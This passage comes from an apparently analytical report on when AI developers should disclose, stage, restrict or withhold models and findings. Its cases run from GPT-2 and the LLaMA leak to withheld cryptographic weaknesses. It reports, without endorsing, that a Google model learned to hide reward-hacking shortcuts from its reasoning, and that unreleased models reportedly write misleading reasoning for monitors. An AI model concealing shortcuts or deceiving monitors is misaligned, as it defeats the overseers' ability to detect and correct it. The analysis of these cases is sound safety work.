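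The disclosure also has a downside for OpenAI, and possibly for everyone. gw inferred from the graph's labels and public remarks by OpenAI staff that five or six months had separated two of the company's large training efforts. Rivals can make the same inference. They also learned that pretraining still yields gains, which may lead them to invest more in it. If the disclosure is meant to slow a race, encouraging competitors to speed up works against that purpose. Nobody has measured this effect, but much of the information was already circulating as rumour, so the added harm may be small. Part of the benefit may be small for the same reason.

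Two weeks is too short to judge whether the disclosure achieved Pachocki's main aim, since no company has yet adopted a common limit. So far the evidence supports the narrower claim that the disclosure prompted a competitor to publish comparable data and let outsiders find weaknesses in the proposal before anyone relied on it.

### A training mistake at Google

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, which Google published in October 2026, describes a mistake in a training run. Google had penalised a model for taking shortcuts and accidentally applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning. An engineer who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the penalty was working, because the shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%. But the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

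Other developers can use this to check their own training code for the same fault, and they can treat a sudden fall in admitted misbehaviour as a possible warning sign. Google presented the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning.

OpenAI researchers had already reported in March 2025 that a model punished for describing its cheating learned to hide the cheating. Google's account adds that a leading company can cause this by accident in a real training run, and gives the size of the effect. Only these additions should count as the benefit of Google's disclosure, not the whole value of knowing that such penalties backfire.

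As a rough estimate, suppose ten developers each have a 20% chance of making this mistake in a year, and Google's account halves that chance. The disclosure then prevents one such mistake a year on average. Researchers could replace these guesses by surveying developers in confidence about whether they had checked for the fault and whether they had found it. A selection effect would remain, because companies choose which accidents to describe, and this one supported a policy Google already had.

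### Putting benefits on the same scale

Benefits are easy to undercount because many leave no record. A student who never starts a project because no model is available does not appear in any database, and a developer who avoids Google's mistake has nothing to report. Williams could detect missing research only because she had unrestricted genes for comparison. Benefits also arrive late and are spread among many people, few of whom will tell a regulator about them.

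The benefits of disclosure are as easy to overstate as the risks. Supporters of a release may cite its downloads or the number of papers that used it, although many of those users would otherwise have picked another model. Crediting the same field of research to each of five open models counts it five times. The concept of marginal risk is meant to prevent the same mistake in estimates of harm, by counting only the harm that a release adds.

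In the threshold inequality, lost benefits are part of C, the cost of restricting. With L at 500 and r at 0.3, as before, a restriction is worthwhile if p exceeds C / 150. Suppose 200 studies used a model in a year, one in 20 produces something worth one unit, and research is the only benefit. Suppose also that 140 of the studies would have gone ahead with another model, and that vetted access would have allowed 40 of the other 60 while averting as much harm as the restriction.

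| What the analyst counts | Studies lost | C | Restrict if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every study that used the model | 200 | 10 | 6.7% |
| Studies that needed this model | 60 | 3 | 2% |
| Studies that vetted access would have ruled out | 20 | 1 | 0.7% |

If p is 4%, an analyst who counts every study will release the model, while one who counts only the additional studies will withhold it. The factor r already excludes harm that would have happened anyway, so without the same correction to C, the comparison is biased towards release.

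Rare benefits can shift the balance back toward disclosure. If the 60 additional studies together had a 10% chance of revealing a flaw whose repair was worth 50 units, their expected value would rise by 5 units, and the threshold would rise from 2% to 5.3%. Someone who counts unlikely catastrophes among the risks should also count unlikely discoveries among the benefits, and explain in equal detail how each would happen.

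Often nobody can say what a study is worth, but it may help to calculate what it would have to be worth to justify release. With p at 4%, restriction would avert an expected loss of 6 units, so the 60 additional studies would have to be worth at least 0.1 units each, on average. If a unit is $10 million, that is $1 million per study. People who disagree about the release can argue about whether that figure is plausible, which is easier than arguing about openness in general. They may still disagree about fairness, because the calculation does not show who bears the loss, and the scientists who gain from the studies are seldom the people who would suffer from the misuse.

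## Choosing a form of release and writing down the grounds

Someone who has estimated the risk, delay and benefit of a disclosure still has to choose among six main options, which range from publishing everything to telling nobody.

### Six options and how they fail

| Option | Evidence that would favour it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Full publication | Attackers already have a good substitute, or huge numbers of people must protect themselves | The developer misjudged the danger and cannot take it back |
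| Staged release | Early misuse would be visible, and somebody is looking for it | Nobody notices the misuse between stages |
| Managed access | Defenders need to use the thing itself, and the developer can tell who they are | Leaks, slow vetting, or a list that leaves out people who need access |
| Notice to those who can fix it | A few organisations can repair the fault for everyone | They delay, or so many must know that the secret gets out |
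| Internal use only | Misuse by outsiders is the main danger, and the developer can control the model | The model or an employee does harm from inside, where no outsider can check |
| No disclosure | No defence exists, and others are unlikely to find it soon | Someone else finds it when nobody has prepared |

A strict option can look justified because nobody compared it with a milder one. In the starting case for the threshold inequality, a restriction that cost 6 units and averted 30% of a 500-unit loss was worthwhile if p exceeded 4%. Suppose that restriction is internal use only, and that managed access to the same model would avert 25% of the loss at a cost of 1.5 units. Managed access is then better than publication if p exceeds 1.5 / (500 × 0.25), or 1.2%. Restricting the model to internal use costs another 4.5 units and averts only another 5% of the loss, so it is better than managed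 access only if p exceeds 18%. If p is 5%, a company that compared internal use with full publication alone would choose internal use, even though managed access is better.

A staged release depends more on monitoring than on the length of the stages. Suppose a model leads to two cases of misuse a month on average, and the developer hears of one case in 20. After three months there is a 74% chance that it has heard of none. If it hears of half the cases, that chance falls to 5%.

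With managed access and private notice, any recipient could leak what they receive. If each has an independent 1% chance of leaking in a year, the chance of at least one leak that year is 11% with 12 recipients, 39% with 50 and 87% with 200.

Complete secrecy sometimes lasts for years. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, worked out the encryption method now called RSA in 1973. Three academics at MIT found it independently four years later, and GCHQ did not admit to its discovery until 1997. In 1974, IBM researchers designing a cipher discovered a powerful general way of attacking ciphers. They strengthened their design against it and, at the US government's request, kept it secret. Academics did not publish the attack until about 1990. Meanwhile, designers elsewhere kept producing ciphers that were vulnerable to it. These are only two cases, and nobody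 involved had AI to help.

### Mythos Preview and its chosen users

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic began a limited release of Claude Mythos Preview through a programme called Project Glasswing. It justified the limits by claiming that the model could find and exploit software flaws on its own better than all but the most skilled people (summarised in Quartz, 2026). In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary*, the programmer Willison (2026) accepted Anthropic's reasoning that the software industry needed time to prepare.

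According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Keeps Its Latest AI Mythos Behind Closed Doors*, the recipients included Amazon, Apple, Microsoft, Cisco, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation, along with roughly 40 organisations that maintain important infrastructure. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for their use of the model.

Anthropic also published a 244-page model card, a document that describes a model's abilities and test results. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that Anthropic had never published one for a model it was not selling. A developer can therefore choose one form of release for a model and another for the evidence about it. Readers of the card could examine Anthropic's reasons in detail, although few could run the model to check them.

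By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had already passed the total of 10,000 flaws mentioned earlier. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that progress now depended on how fast people could verify, disclose and patch flaws, rather than how fast they could find them. The speed of repair therefore matters a great deal for how long a restriction should last. If maintainers could repair 500 flaws a week from the day of the announcement, the first 10,000 would take them until 25 August, even if nobody found any more. Attackers could download GLM-5.3 also in August. The figure of 500 is invented, but Anthropic could publish the real one.

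The company later widened the programme. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* reports that many partners were using the model to write patches and to check software before releasing it, and that trusted security teams could ask for the tools the partners used to search for flaws. Using the model to write patches directly addresses the shortage of repairs.

The count of 10,000 flaws is weaker evidence of benefit than it sounds. Anthropic was reporting on its own programme, and finding a flaw protects nobody until someone repairs it. The partners would also have found some of the flaws with other models, since OpenAI's GPT-5.5 appeared in the same month. A better measure would be the share of flaws that users had patched by August, compared with the share in similar software outside the programme.

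Managed access also depends on keeping unauthorised users out. FeedBagel's *Anthropic Restricts Claude Mythos AI Access Through Project Glasswing for Security Research* carries a headline about such users reaching the model. A headline on a news aggregator is poor evidence, but anyone judging the programme would want to know whether it is true and what those users did. They would also want to know what was supposed to end the restriction, because Anthropic announced no plan for a commercial release when it introduced the model.

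### Protein-design data in tiers

In October 2025, *Science* published a paper by Bruce Wittmann and colleagues on how companies that sell custom DNA screen orders for dangerous sequences, including those for proteins designed with AI. Some of the data and code behind the paper could help a person evade the screening. The researchers sorted this material into tiers by hazard and entrusted it to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation.

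A researcher who wants the material applies to IBBIS, giving a name, an institution and an intended use. Biosecurity experts review the request. Successful applicants sign an agreement suited to the material's tier, which includes a promise not to pass the material on. The scheme has its own endowment, so it does not depend on the authors' goodwill or their next grant. It also has rules for moving material to a less restricted tier when the danger falls, and for appointing a successor if IBBIS closes.

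This is close to what the US advisory board wanted for the bird flu papers in 2012 but could not set up in time. The main difference is that Wittmann and colleagues had the scheme ready when their paper came out. Because an independent body reviews requests, the authors also do not choose who may check their work.

The scheme offers less control than Anthropic has over Mythos Preview, because IBBIS cannot retrieve a file from a laboratory's computer and relies on a signed promise. Vetting can also exclude the wrong people, such as a good scientist at a little-known university. Figures on applications, refusals, waiting times and breaches would show how often either problem occurs.

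### Keeping a model inside the company

The debate at Anthropic and OpenAI about internal-only models is largely about control. Sources told Mills that the strongest unreleased models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Restricting such a model to employees reduces misuse by outsiders, but does much less to stop the model from acting against its instructions. The attack on Hugging Face in July came from models that OpenAI had not released.

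The value of r therefore depends on where the danger comes from. Suppose internal use averts 60% of the harm from outsiders and none of the harm from loss of control. If each kind of harm makes up half the expected loss, r is 0.3, and the threshold in the starting case stays at 4%. If loss of control makes up nine tenths, r falls to 0.06 and the threshold rises to 20%. So the case for internal use as the remedy weakens as one takes the employees' fears more seriously.

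Anthropic's spokesperson accepted much of this, replying that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. The spokesperson said that the company's responsibility begins in training and covers its own use of its models, and that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow more work on security. Some insiders go further and want companies to stop training new models. Others would keep the models internal and let outsiders benefit through products for business, science and mathematics, which amounts to a form of managed access.

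Outsiders cannot tell how representative Mills's anonymous sources are. A company also has a commercial reason to keep its best model internal, since it can use the model to speed up its own research while competitors cannot. A decision to keep a model internal needs a written justification as much as a release does. The justification should cover which employees may use the model, for what purposes, and who monitors them.

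### The cryptographic weaknesses

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a theoretical attack on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind the new standards meant to withstand quantum computers. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the company had first shown the work to the US government and a group of outside cryptographers. Five days later, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they were withholding separate findings about cryptography already in use.

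Treating the two differently is reasonable. The lattice attack would need a kind of quantum computer that nobody has built, so attackers gain little from reading about it now. Publication also let cryptographers test the new standards before most of the world had adopted them, and they soon judged the attack interesting but no threat to anything in use. The withheld weaknesses might be useful to an attacker much sooner.

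Anthropic and OpenAI say they have consulted closely with the US government on "what to disclose and when". They have withheld their methods, the names of the affected algorithms and the exact dates of discovery. They have also limited access to the findings and are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) heard from its American partner through classified channels.

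The US government had issued two notices on 2 December that differed sharply in tone. In one, the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and protects military networks, urged the owners of the most sensitive US systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum encryption. It told them to find and remove several cryptographic methods that many websites and cryptocurrencies use. In the other, the NSA and two other agencies said that recent advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography concerned.

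Both notices could be accurate. Military secrets may need protection for decades, and the NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to decrypt later. A card payment needs protection for much less time. But *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that even security experts struggled to tell how serious the threat was. Bitcoin fell sharply and shares in security companies soared. In *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto), the cryptographer Edoardo Persichetti called such a warning from the NSA "quite rare". Its rarity may have alarmed people more than its wording.

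The companies issued their statement of 5 December partly to calm speculation. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) describes what people had speculated in the absence of information, including fears that banks were days or weeks from being vulnerable.

Outsiders still cannot check:

- which algorithms the weaknesses affect
- whether an attack would need a quantum computer
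- whether the weaknesses break those algorithms or only make them somewhat less secure
- when the companies found the weaknesses and reported them
- whether the NSA already knew

The NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and that there was no immediate threat. His confirmation is useful because the agency is outside both companies and has its own experts, but Martin's report does not establish how far those experts could test the finding themselves.

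*Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects experts' guesses about the rest. The chief executive of Cloudflare, an internet company that received a briefing, advised people to assume that the finding affects both RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, the two methods that protect most of the web. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptographic library, inferred from the NSA's guidance that the finding may be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, thought people were reading too much into the notices.

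If Valsorda is right, the government has already given capable attackers a good hint while leaving ordinary defenders unsure what to replace first. If he is wrong, some defenders will rush to replace the wrong thing. Soghoian fears that a rushed change of encryption could bring down important systems.

### Who decides about the cryptography

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request, according to two anonymous sources cited in a Reuters report carried by Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). The agency has also proposed security clearances for sensitive work and a "first look" at significant findings. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

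Pausing research is a bigger step than withholding a result, because it also stops the companies from finding the next weakness before an adversary does. One source estimated that Anthropic lost nearly two months, and noted estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind. Soghoian, a security expert and critic of the NSA, told Reuters that foreign companies would do the work that Americans could not. Staffing is also a problem, because the government may classify research by some cryptographers from other countries, who could then no longer read their own work.

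OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to decide "who sees what when". The best argument for this view is that the NSA may know what foreign intelligence services can already do, and a company cannot. But the NSA also gains from weaknesses that let it read other people's messages, so it has a conflict of interest when it advises on secrecy. The US government has a formal procedure for such conflicts, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which several agencies weigh disclosing a flaw against keeping it for intelligence work. Soghoian considers the process tilted towards secrecy. It is not publicly known whether officials used it here.

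### What a written justification contains

Much of the confusion in December arose because nobody outside could see the reasoning. Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) offers a starting point for writing it down, with six recommendations:

- researchers should report what their paper contributes and why they did the work, its possible consequences, and the computing power it took
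- they should make discussion of consequences a normal part of research
- research leaders should review consequences early, including when a project is only an idea
- leaders should commend people who point out possible harms
- conferences and journals should assess how well authors have considered consequences
- a separate process should decide whether a paper is too risky to publish

Partnership on AI wants authors to focus on the extra ability their own work creates, and to cite others for risks shared by a whole field. A small improvement needs only a short statement. This saves effort, but even a small improvement can push a harmful technology past a tipping point, which is one reason for the separate process. Reporting the computing power used helps to estimate counterfactual possession, because it indicates who could afford to repeat the work.

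The recommendations were written for research papers, and companies now announce many of their most important decisions in blog posts that no conference reviews. They also leave out what would let anyone find out later whether a decision was right. A fuller justification would contain:

1. The causal claim, naming who would do what with the information and why the chosen option would prevent it.
2. The evidence for the claim, with a grade for its quality.
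3. The threshold, with ranges for p, L, r and C, and the result for the next mildest option.
4. Predictions with dates and probabilities.
5. An expiry date, after which the restriction lapses unless someone renews it and gives reasons.
6. The person or body that decides, what they stand to gain, and who can overrule them.

Readers can use the first three items to criticize the decision now and the others to check it later. A sensitive case may need both a public and a confidential version of the record, but the dates and the decision-maker's name can nearly always be public.

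If-then commitments make an expiry date more flexible. Holden Karnofsky, who popularised the term in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, gave the example of a model that could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction. If a developer finds that its model can do this, then it must make sure users can't easily get that help. The developer can agree to the rule before it knows whether the rule will be a burden, which makes agreement easier.

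The wording of the "if" can determine whether a promise takes effect. In the earlier example of a trial in which all 50 people failed, the true success rate could still have been almost 6%. After such a trial, a promise to restrict a model "if tests show that it helps novices succeed" would not take effect, but a promise to restrict it "unless tests rule out a success rate above 1%" would. Anthropic used the second kind of reasoning when it applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

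Companies can also break or rewrite these promises, and the developer usually runs the test that decides whether the condition has been met. Both problems are smaller if an outside body runs the test and the company has to publish any change to its promise before the change takes effect. Commitments should also cover release as well as restriction. A company that promises to restrict a model if it proves dangerous can also promise to release it if a comparable one becomes free to download.

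### The form filled in for the cryptography case

The entries below use only public facts. They cover the decision to withhold the algorithms' names and the methods, but not the research pause.

| Item | What is public | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Causal claim | Organisations can adopt the new standards without knowing the method, so publishing it now would mainly help attackers | Whether they need the names to decide what to replace first |
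| Evidence of danger | The companies' statement; the NCSC's confirmation | The algorithms, the resources an attack would take, a review that outsiders can read |
| Evidence about rediscovery | Two companies found weaknesses separately in recent months | Whether they found the same one, and how much computing power it took |
| Threshold | Nothing | p, L, r and C |
| Predictions | Both companies will have moved their systems by mid-2027; Whitehouse does not expect criminals to exploit the weakness | Probabilities, and a date for the second prediction |
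| Expiry date | Nothing | A date or event that would lead to publication |
| Who decides | The companies, in consultation with the US government | Who has the last word, under what law, and who can appeal |

A developer's unsupported statement rates "very low" on the ladder of evidence proposed earlier. The NCSC's confirmation probably provides much stronger evidence that the weaknesses exist, but adds little about how useful they would be to an attacker.

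The causal claim is stronger for the methods than for the names. Replacement algorithms already exist, so a bank can protect itself without learning how the old ones fail. Owners of the master-key locks could not, because they had no cheap replacement. But a bank with hundreds of systems has to choose where to begin, and naming an algorithm would help it choose. Naming it would also show attackers where to look. How much that would help them depends on how many have already drawn Valsorda's conclusion.

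Timing may be the deciding factor. The simple model of replication estimates the chance that the method stays secret until people have moved to the new standards. If the first independent discovery would take four years on average, as it did with RSA, there is an 86% chance that nobody else has the method by the middle of 2027, when Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish, and a 36% chance that nobody else has it by the end of 2030, the British deadline for the highest-priority systems. If the average is six months, which is closer to the recent gaps between AI models, the chances fall to 31% and less than one in 3,000. With a six-month average, secrecy would protect the quickest companies for a while but give most other organisations hardly any protection.

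Keeping the method secret until 2030 would not protect messages that someone records before then. Each month an organisation keeps using the old encryption adds to what an adversary can read once the method is known. This is a reason to make the public warning as persuasive as possible. The NCSC says that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of British internet traffic, so less remains to be done than some of December's speculation implied, though the remaining systems may be the hardest to change.

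The gaps in the last rows of the form would be the easiest to fill, and the companies could fill them without revealing anything about the mathematics. They could promise to name the algorithms on 30 June 2027 unless they publish reasons for a delay, and to name them within a week if another group announces the same weakness or investigators find someone using it. They could also promise to publish the methods later, on a date that depends on the share of important systems that have moved. The companies have been consulting the government about each disclosure, so such promises would mean little unless the NSA also agreed to them.

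## Checking a norm against what happened

Even when a company has set a date for publication and stated its reasons, it is hard to tell afterwards whether it decided well, because no one can see what would have happened if it had chosen differently. If a developer withholds a model and no harm follows, the rule may have prevented harm or been unnecessary. If the developer releases the model and nobody sees any harm, there may have been none, it may come later, or the victims may not have reported it. Even visible misuse doesn't show that withholding the model would have prevented the harm, since the people responsible might have used a different one.

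### How much silence proves

Suppose an evaluator thinks there is an even chance that a release will lead to serious misuse within a year, and the year passes without a report. Let h be the original estimate and s the chance that monitoring would have caught the misuse. The chance that it happened unseen is then

h(1 − s) / (1 − hs)

If monitoring would have caught 90% of serious misuse, the estimate falls from 50% to 9%. If it would have caught only 20%, the estimate falls only to 44%, so the evaluator learns very little from a year in which no serious misuse was detected.

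An absence of reported harm after a developer withholds a model is even weaker evidence, because people who thought the model was safe and people who thought withholding it would prevent harm both expected that result. Their disagreement becomes testable mainly if the developer later releases the model or someone else publishes an equivalent one, both of which happened with GPT-2.

### GPT-2, stage by stage

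When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it worried that people would use the model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, fill social media with abusive or fake posts, and automate spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money). It had trained four versions of different sizes, measured in parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), and it released them from smallest to largest.

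| Date in 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI reported at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | The four fears |
| May | 355 million | A set of sample outputs and a simple detector |
| 20 August | 774 million | More than five groups had replicated GPT-2 |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | "No strong evidence of misuse so far" |

According to *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), OpenAI hoped the delay would give it time to check the model for bias, prepare for misuse and let the public get used to large language models. OpenAI gave four universities and research centres early access to the full model and monitored public forums. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's own account, reports that some people discussed misusing GPT-2, but they seemed to know little about machine learning, and the discussion died down after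 the May release. OpenAI concedes there that well-resourced groups, such as state agencies, are much harder to monitor.

The monitoring also had a more ordinary weakness, which was that it could miss misuse nobody had disclosed. In the last days of October 2019, Max Weiss, a Harvard student, used a retrained GPT-2 to send 1,001 fake comments to a US government website collecting opinions on a change to Idaho's Medicaid programme. They made up more than half of all the comments received. This was a demonstration and did no harm, because Weiss told the officials and withdrew the comments, but a less scrupulous person could have done the same and told nobody. OpenAI published its reassuring statement about a week after the experiment, and the public learned of the experiment only in December.

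### Did anything decide the next stage?

A staged release is useful as a test only if some result would stop it. In August, OpenAI wrote that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version could change its plan to release the full model, but it gave no threshold. Its partners at Cornell University had found that 72% of readers in one group judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for articles from *The New York Times*. OpenAI announced the release of a larger model in the same post in which it said such results made it more cautious about releasing language models.

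OpenAI's reasoning in November was also open to question, because comparing each release only with the one before makes every increase look small. Cornell's volunteers gave the full model's text an average credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.07 for the 355-million one. OpenAI called the 0.19-point increase over the 774-million version small and said this made release more attractive. But the increase over the 355-million version, released in May, was 0.84 points, and most of it had come with the 774-million version in August.

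One aim of the delay was to improve detection of the model's text. OpenAI wrote in August that a working detector would probably need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. By November its own detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, which the company said was not enough to use the detector alone. OpenAI released the full model before its detector met the August standard.

By then, however, withholding the full model protected little, because another model of the same size was already public. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, who had recently been students at Brown University, published it on 22 August, two days after OpenAI noted that nobody had yet published one. They had used roughly $50,000 worth of cloud computing. The withholding therefore kept a full-sized model from the public for 189 days rather than the 264 that OpenAI's own schedule implies. Several other groups, including Hugging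 Face and the makers of Grover, had held back, but a single release was enough to make a full-sized model public.

### What later years show about the fears

All four kinds of misuse have since happened, mostly with other models. By 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, had counted more than 1,200 sites of largely AI-written news. In 2022 the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher retrained GPT-J, an open model, on posts from an abusive forum and had it publish more than 30,000 messages there. OpenAI announced in May 2024 that it had stopped five covert influence campaigns that used its hosted models, though none seemed to have gained much of an audience by using them. In a 2024 phishing experiment led by Fredrik Heiding, 54% of recipients clicked the link in emails written entirely by AI. The rate was the same for emails written by human experts and 12% for generic emails. The most costly known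 impersonations have used cloned voices and video, which GPT-2 could not produce.

OpenAI was broadly right about how people would misuse text generators, but the misuse came with later models than the one it warned about. It deserves only modest credit for the forecast, because its categories of misuse were broad and it gave no dates or probabilities.

GPT-2's later history is a fair test of whether the delay was needed. The full model has been free to download since 2019, and for more than a year it was among the best text generators that anyone could run privately. If it had been dangerous enough to justify withholding, there should have been a visible wave of misuse in 2020, but none is on record. Some misuse surely went unnoticed, as the Medicaid comments would have, but the delay probably prevented very little. It also did little harm, since researchers could work with the smaller versions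 in the meantime.

The case for the delay then rests on its value as practice. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director at the time, told MIT Technology Review that the field would need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that someone had to create them where none existed. Oren Etzioni, who ran the institute behind Grover, praised the gradual process but doubted that the fanfare was warranted. Other developers copied the process, so OpenAI did set a precedent. But the precedent was weaker evidence about when withholding works than it could have been, because OpenAI never said what result would have changed its mind.

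*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* proposes that a neutral "staged release board", rather than the developer, choose who gets early access. Outside auditors may otherwise fear losing their access if they publish something unflattering.

### The LLaMA leak as a natural experiment

Developers usually release the models they consider safest. If little harm follows, that may be because openness is harmless or because the developers chose well. A leak avoids this problem because the developer does not choose the model or the date.

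On 24 February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters, and offered the weights to researchers it approved case by case. A week later someone posted them on the forum 4chan. On 10 March the programmer Georgi Gerganov published software that could run the smaller versions on a laptop, and three days after that a Stanford team showed that less than $600 was enough to train one to follow instructions. Two US senators wrote to Meta in June to ask how the leak had happened. In July Meta released the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download.

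The leak is good evidence about managed access to weights, which in this case lasted seven days. It is much weaker evidence about whether open weights cause harm, and nobody seems to have published an estimate of the harm it did. Everyone with an internet connection gained access at once, so there is no unaffected group to compare. In March 2023, OpenAI had also just begun selling programmers access to the model behind ChatGPT, and it launched GPT-4 on the 14th. A rise in spam that spring could have come from any of the three.

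A researcher could still separate some of the causes by comparing spam in English and Japanese. Meta had trained LLaMA mainly on English, with some text in other languages that use the Latin or Cyrillic alphabets, whereas ChatGPT also wrote passable Japanese. If spam rose equally in both languages, LLaMA was probably not the main cause. If it rose much more in English, the leak would be a more likely cause, although spammers might have had other reasons to favour English. The comparison requires old spam records in both languages, which are held mostly by email companies.

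### Before and after, with a comparison

For an ordinary release, a researcher can apply difference-in-differences, the method from the study of engineered mice, to reports of harm. The comparison is a category of harm that the release should not have affected. Suppose that reports in the affected category rise from 100 to 160 a month, while reports in the comparison category rise from 200 to 260, a factor of 1.3. Without the release, the affected category would be expected to grow by the same factor, to 130 reports a month, so the 160 reports are about 23% more than expected.

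This calculation assumes that the two categories would otherwise have grown by the same percentage. If they would have grown by the same number of reports, the excess disappears, because both rose by 60. Neither assumption is always right. An analyst can check which one held in earlier years, and should choose before seeing the results, since someone who waits can pick the assumption that gives the answer they like.

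Reporting habits can matter just as much. Suppose victims report 10% of incidents before the release, and news coverage of the model raises this to 12.3% in the affected category only. The 100 reports then represent 1,000 incidents and the 160 represent about 1,300. This 30% rise is the same as in the comparison category, so the release has had no effect. Surveys that ask a random sample of people whether they have been victims avoid this problem, but they are slower and more expensive than counting reports.

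The other difficulty is that the figures vary by chance. If each figure comes from a single month and the reports are independent, the 95% interval for the effect runs from a fall of 10% to a rise of 68%. If the figures are averages over a year on each side, the interval narrows to a rise of 13% to 35%. A developer who checks for harm one month after a release usually can't tell a large effect from none.

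The comparison category also has to be one that the new model doesn't affect. The comparison understates the harm if the model helps criminals with both kinds of fraud, and overstates it if criminals switch from the comparison kind to the kind being studied.

### Scoring the forecasts

If a written justification includes dated predictions, readers can also check those against what happened. Forecasters often use the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If a developer gives a 5% chance of a documented attack within a year and a critic gives 60%, and no attack occurs, the developer scores 0.0025 and the critic 0.36. If an attack does occur, they score 0.9025 and 0.16.

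One outcome rarely shows which forecast was better, particularly when the forecasts are close. Suppose the developer puts the chance of an attack within a year at 5% and the critic puts it at 20%. A year without an attack is only 1.2 times as likely if the developer is right. If 20 similar releases each go a year without an attack, that result is about 31 times as likely if the developer is right, because 0.95²⁰ is 36% and 0.8²⁰ is about 1%. This is a reason to score an industry's predictions together, though releases that share the same attackers are not 20 independent tests.

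A panel of forecasters can estimate the chance of harm if a company releases a model and the chance if it does not, but only the estimate for the choice the company makes can be scored against what happens. A good record on scored estimates is some reason to trust the same forecasters on the ones that can't be scored. For the rarest and worst harms, even a large set of forecasts will contain almost no events to learn from.

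### Open image models and sexual deepfakes

The best outcome data on open weights concern images. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) searched for deepfake models on Hugging Face and Civitai, two sites where people share modified image models. A deepfake model is one that someone has retrained to produce realistic pictures of a particular real person. On Civitai they found 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity", which people had downloaded almost 15 million times between November 2022 and the end of 2024.

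Of the roughly 2,000 deepfake models they examined more closely, 96% depicted women. Some of the women were not well known, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Many of the descriptions hinted at sexual use, although Civitai's rules prohibited sexual images of real people. Someone with a good home computer could make such a model in about 15 minutes from as few as 20 photographs. About 2,800 users had uploaded the celebrity models, and one user had uploaded 975 of them.

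These are counts of models and downloads, not of images or victims. One download could lead to thousands of images or none, and the counts leave out anything people share privately. Hawkins and colleagues did not generate any images, for ethical reasons, and judged each model's purpose from its name, tags and description. They cite a survey in which 15% of American high school students had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone connected with their school. That comes closer to measuring harm, but it doesn't show which tools people used.

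The study offers stronger evidence of cause than most evidence about misuse does. Every one of these models is a modified copy of weights that a developer published, so they could not exist in this form without open weights. The timing also supports a causal link, since uploads of celebrity models jumped in August 2024, when Black Forest Labs released Flux, a higher-quality open image model that was cheap to retrain. By December, 44% of the small add-on models for Flux on Civitai depicted identifiable people.

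The number of images the releases added is less certain. Some of the people who made deepfakes with Flux would otherwise have used Stable Diffusion, so the jump in total uploads is more informative than Flux's share of them. Hawkins and colleagues had no comparison group for August 2024, and better retraining methods were spreading at about the same time. Skilled people had also long been able to make such pictures with Photoshop. Closed models don't always prevent them either. In January 2026, regulators in several countries opened inquiries after users of Grok, xAI's hosted chatbot, made large numbers of sexualised images of real people. A company can choose to switch off such a feature in a hosted model, but nobody can do that for Flux.

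Comparing the two sites suggests that hosting rules matter as well as the release of the weights. In the study, 11% of the Stable Diffusion versions sampled from Civitai were deepfake models, compared with 0.3% of those from Hugging Face. Hugging Face prohibited content published without the consent of the people shown, while Civitai's policy was less clear. The comparison is rough because the sites attract different users and the researchers selected models from them in slightly different ways.

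Civitai's commitment in May 2025 to remove deepfakes of identifiable people may allow a better test (Oxford Internet Institute, 2025). A researcher could compare uploads and downloads on Civitai before and after that date with those on sites that changed nothing, and check whether the removed models reappeared elsewhere. If most of them did, removal would mainly have moved the problem. If total downloads fell sharply, a rule for hosting sites would have achieved a reduction that no rule about release could, because the weights of Flux and Stable Diffusion were already public.

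### Cheap open models and resold access

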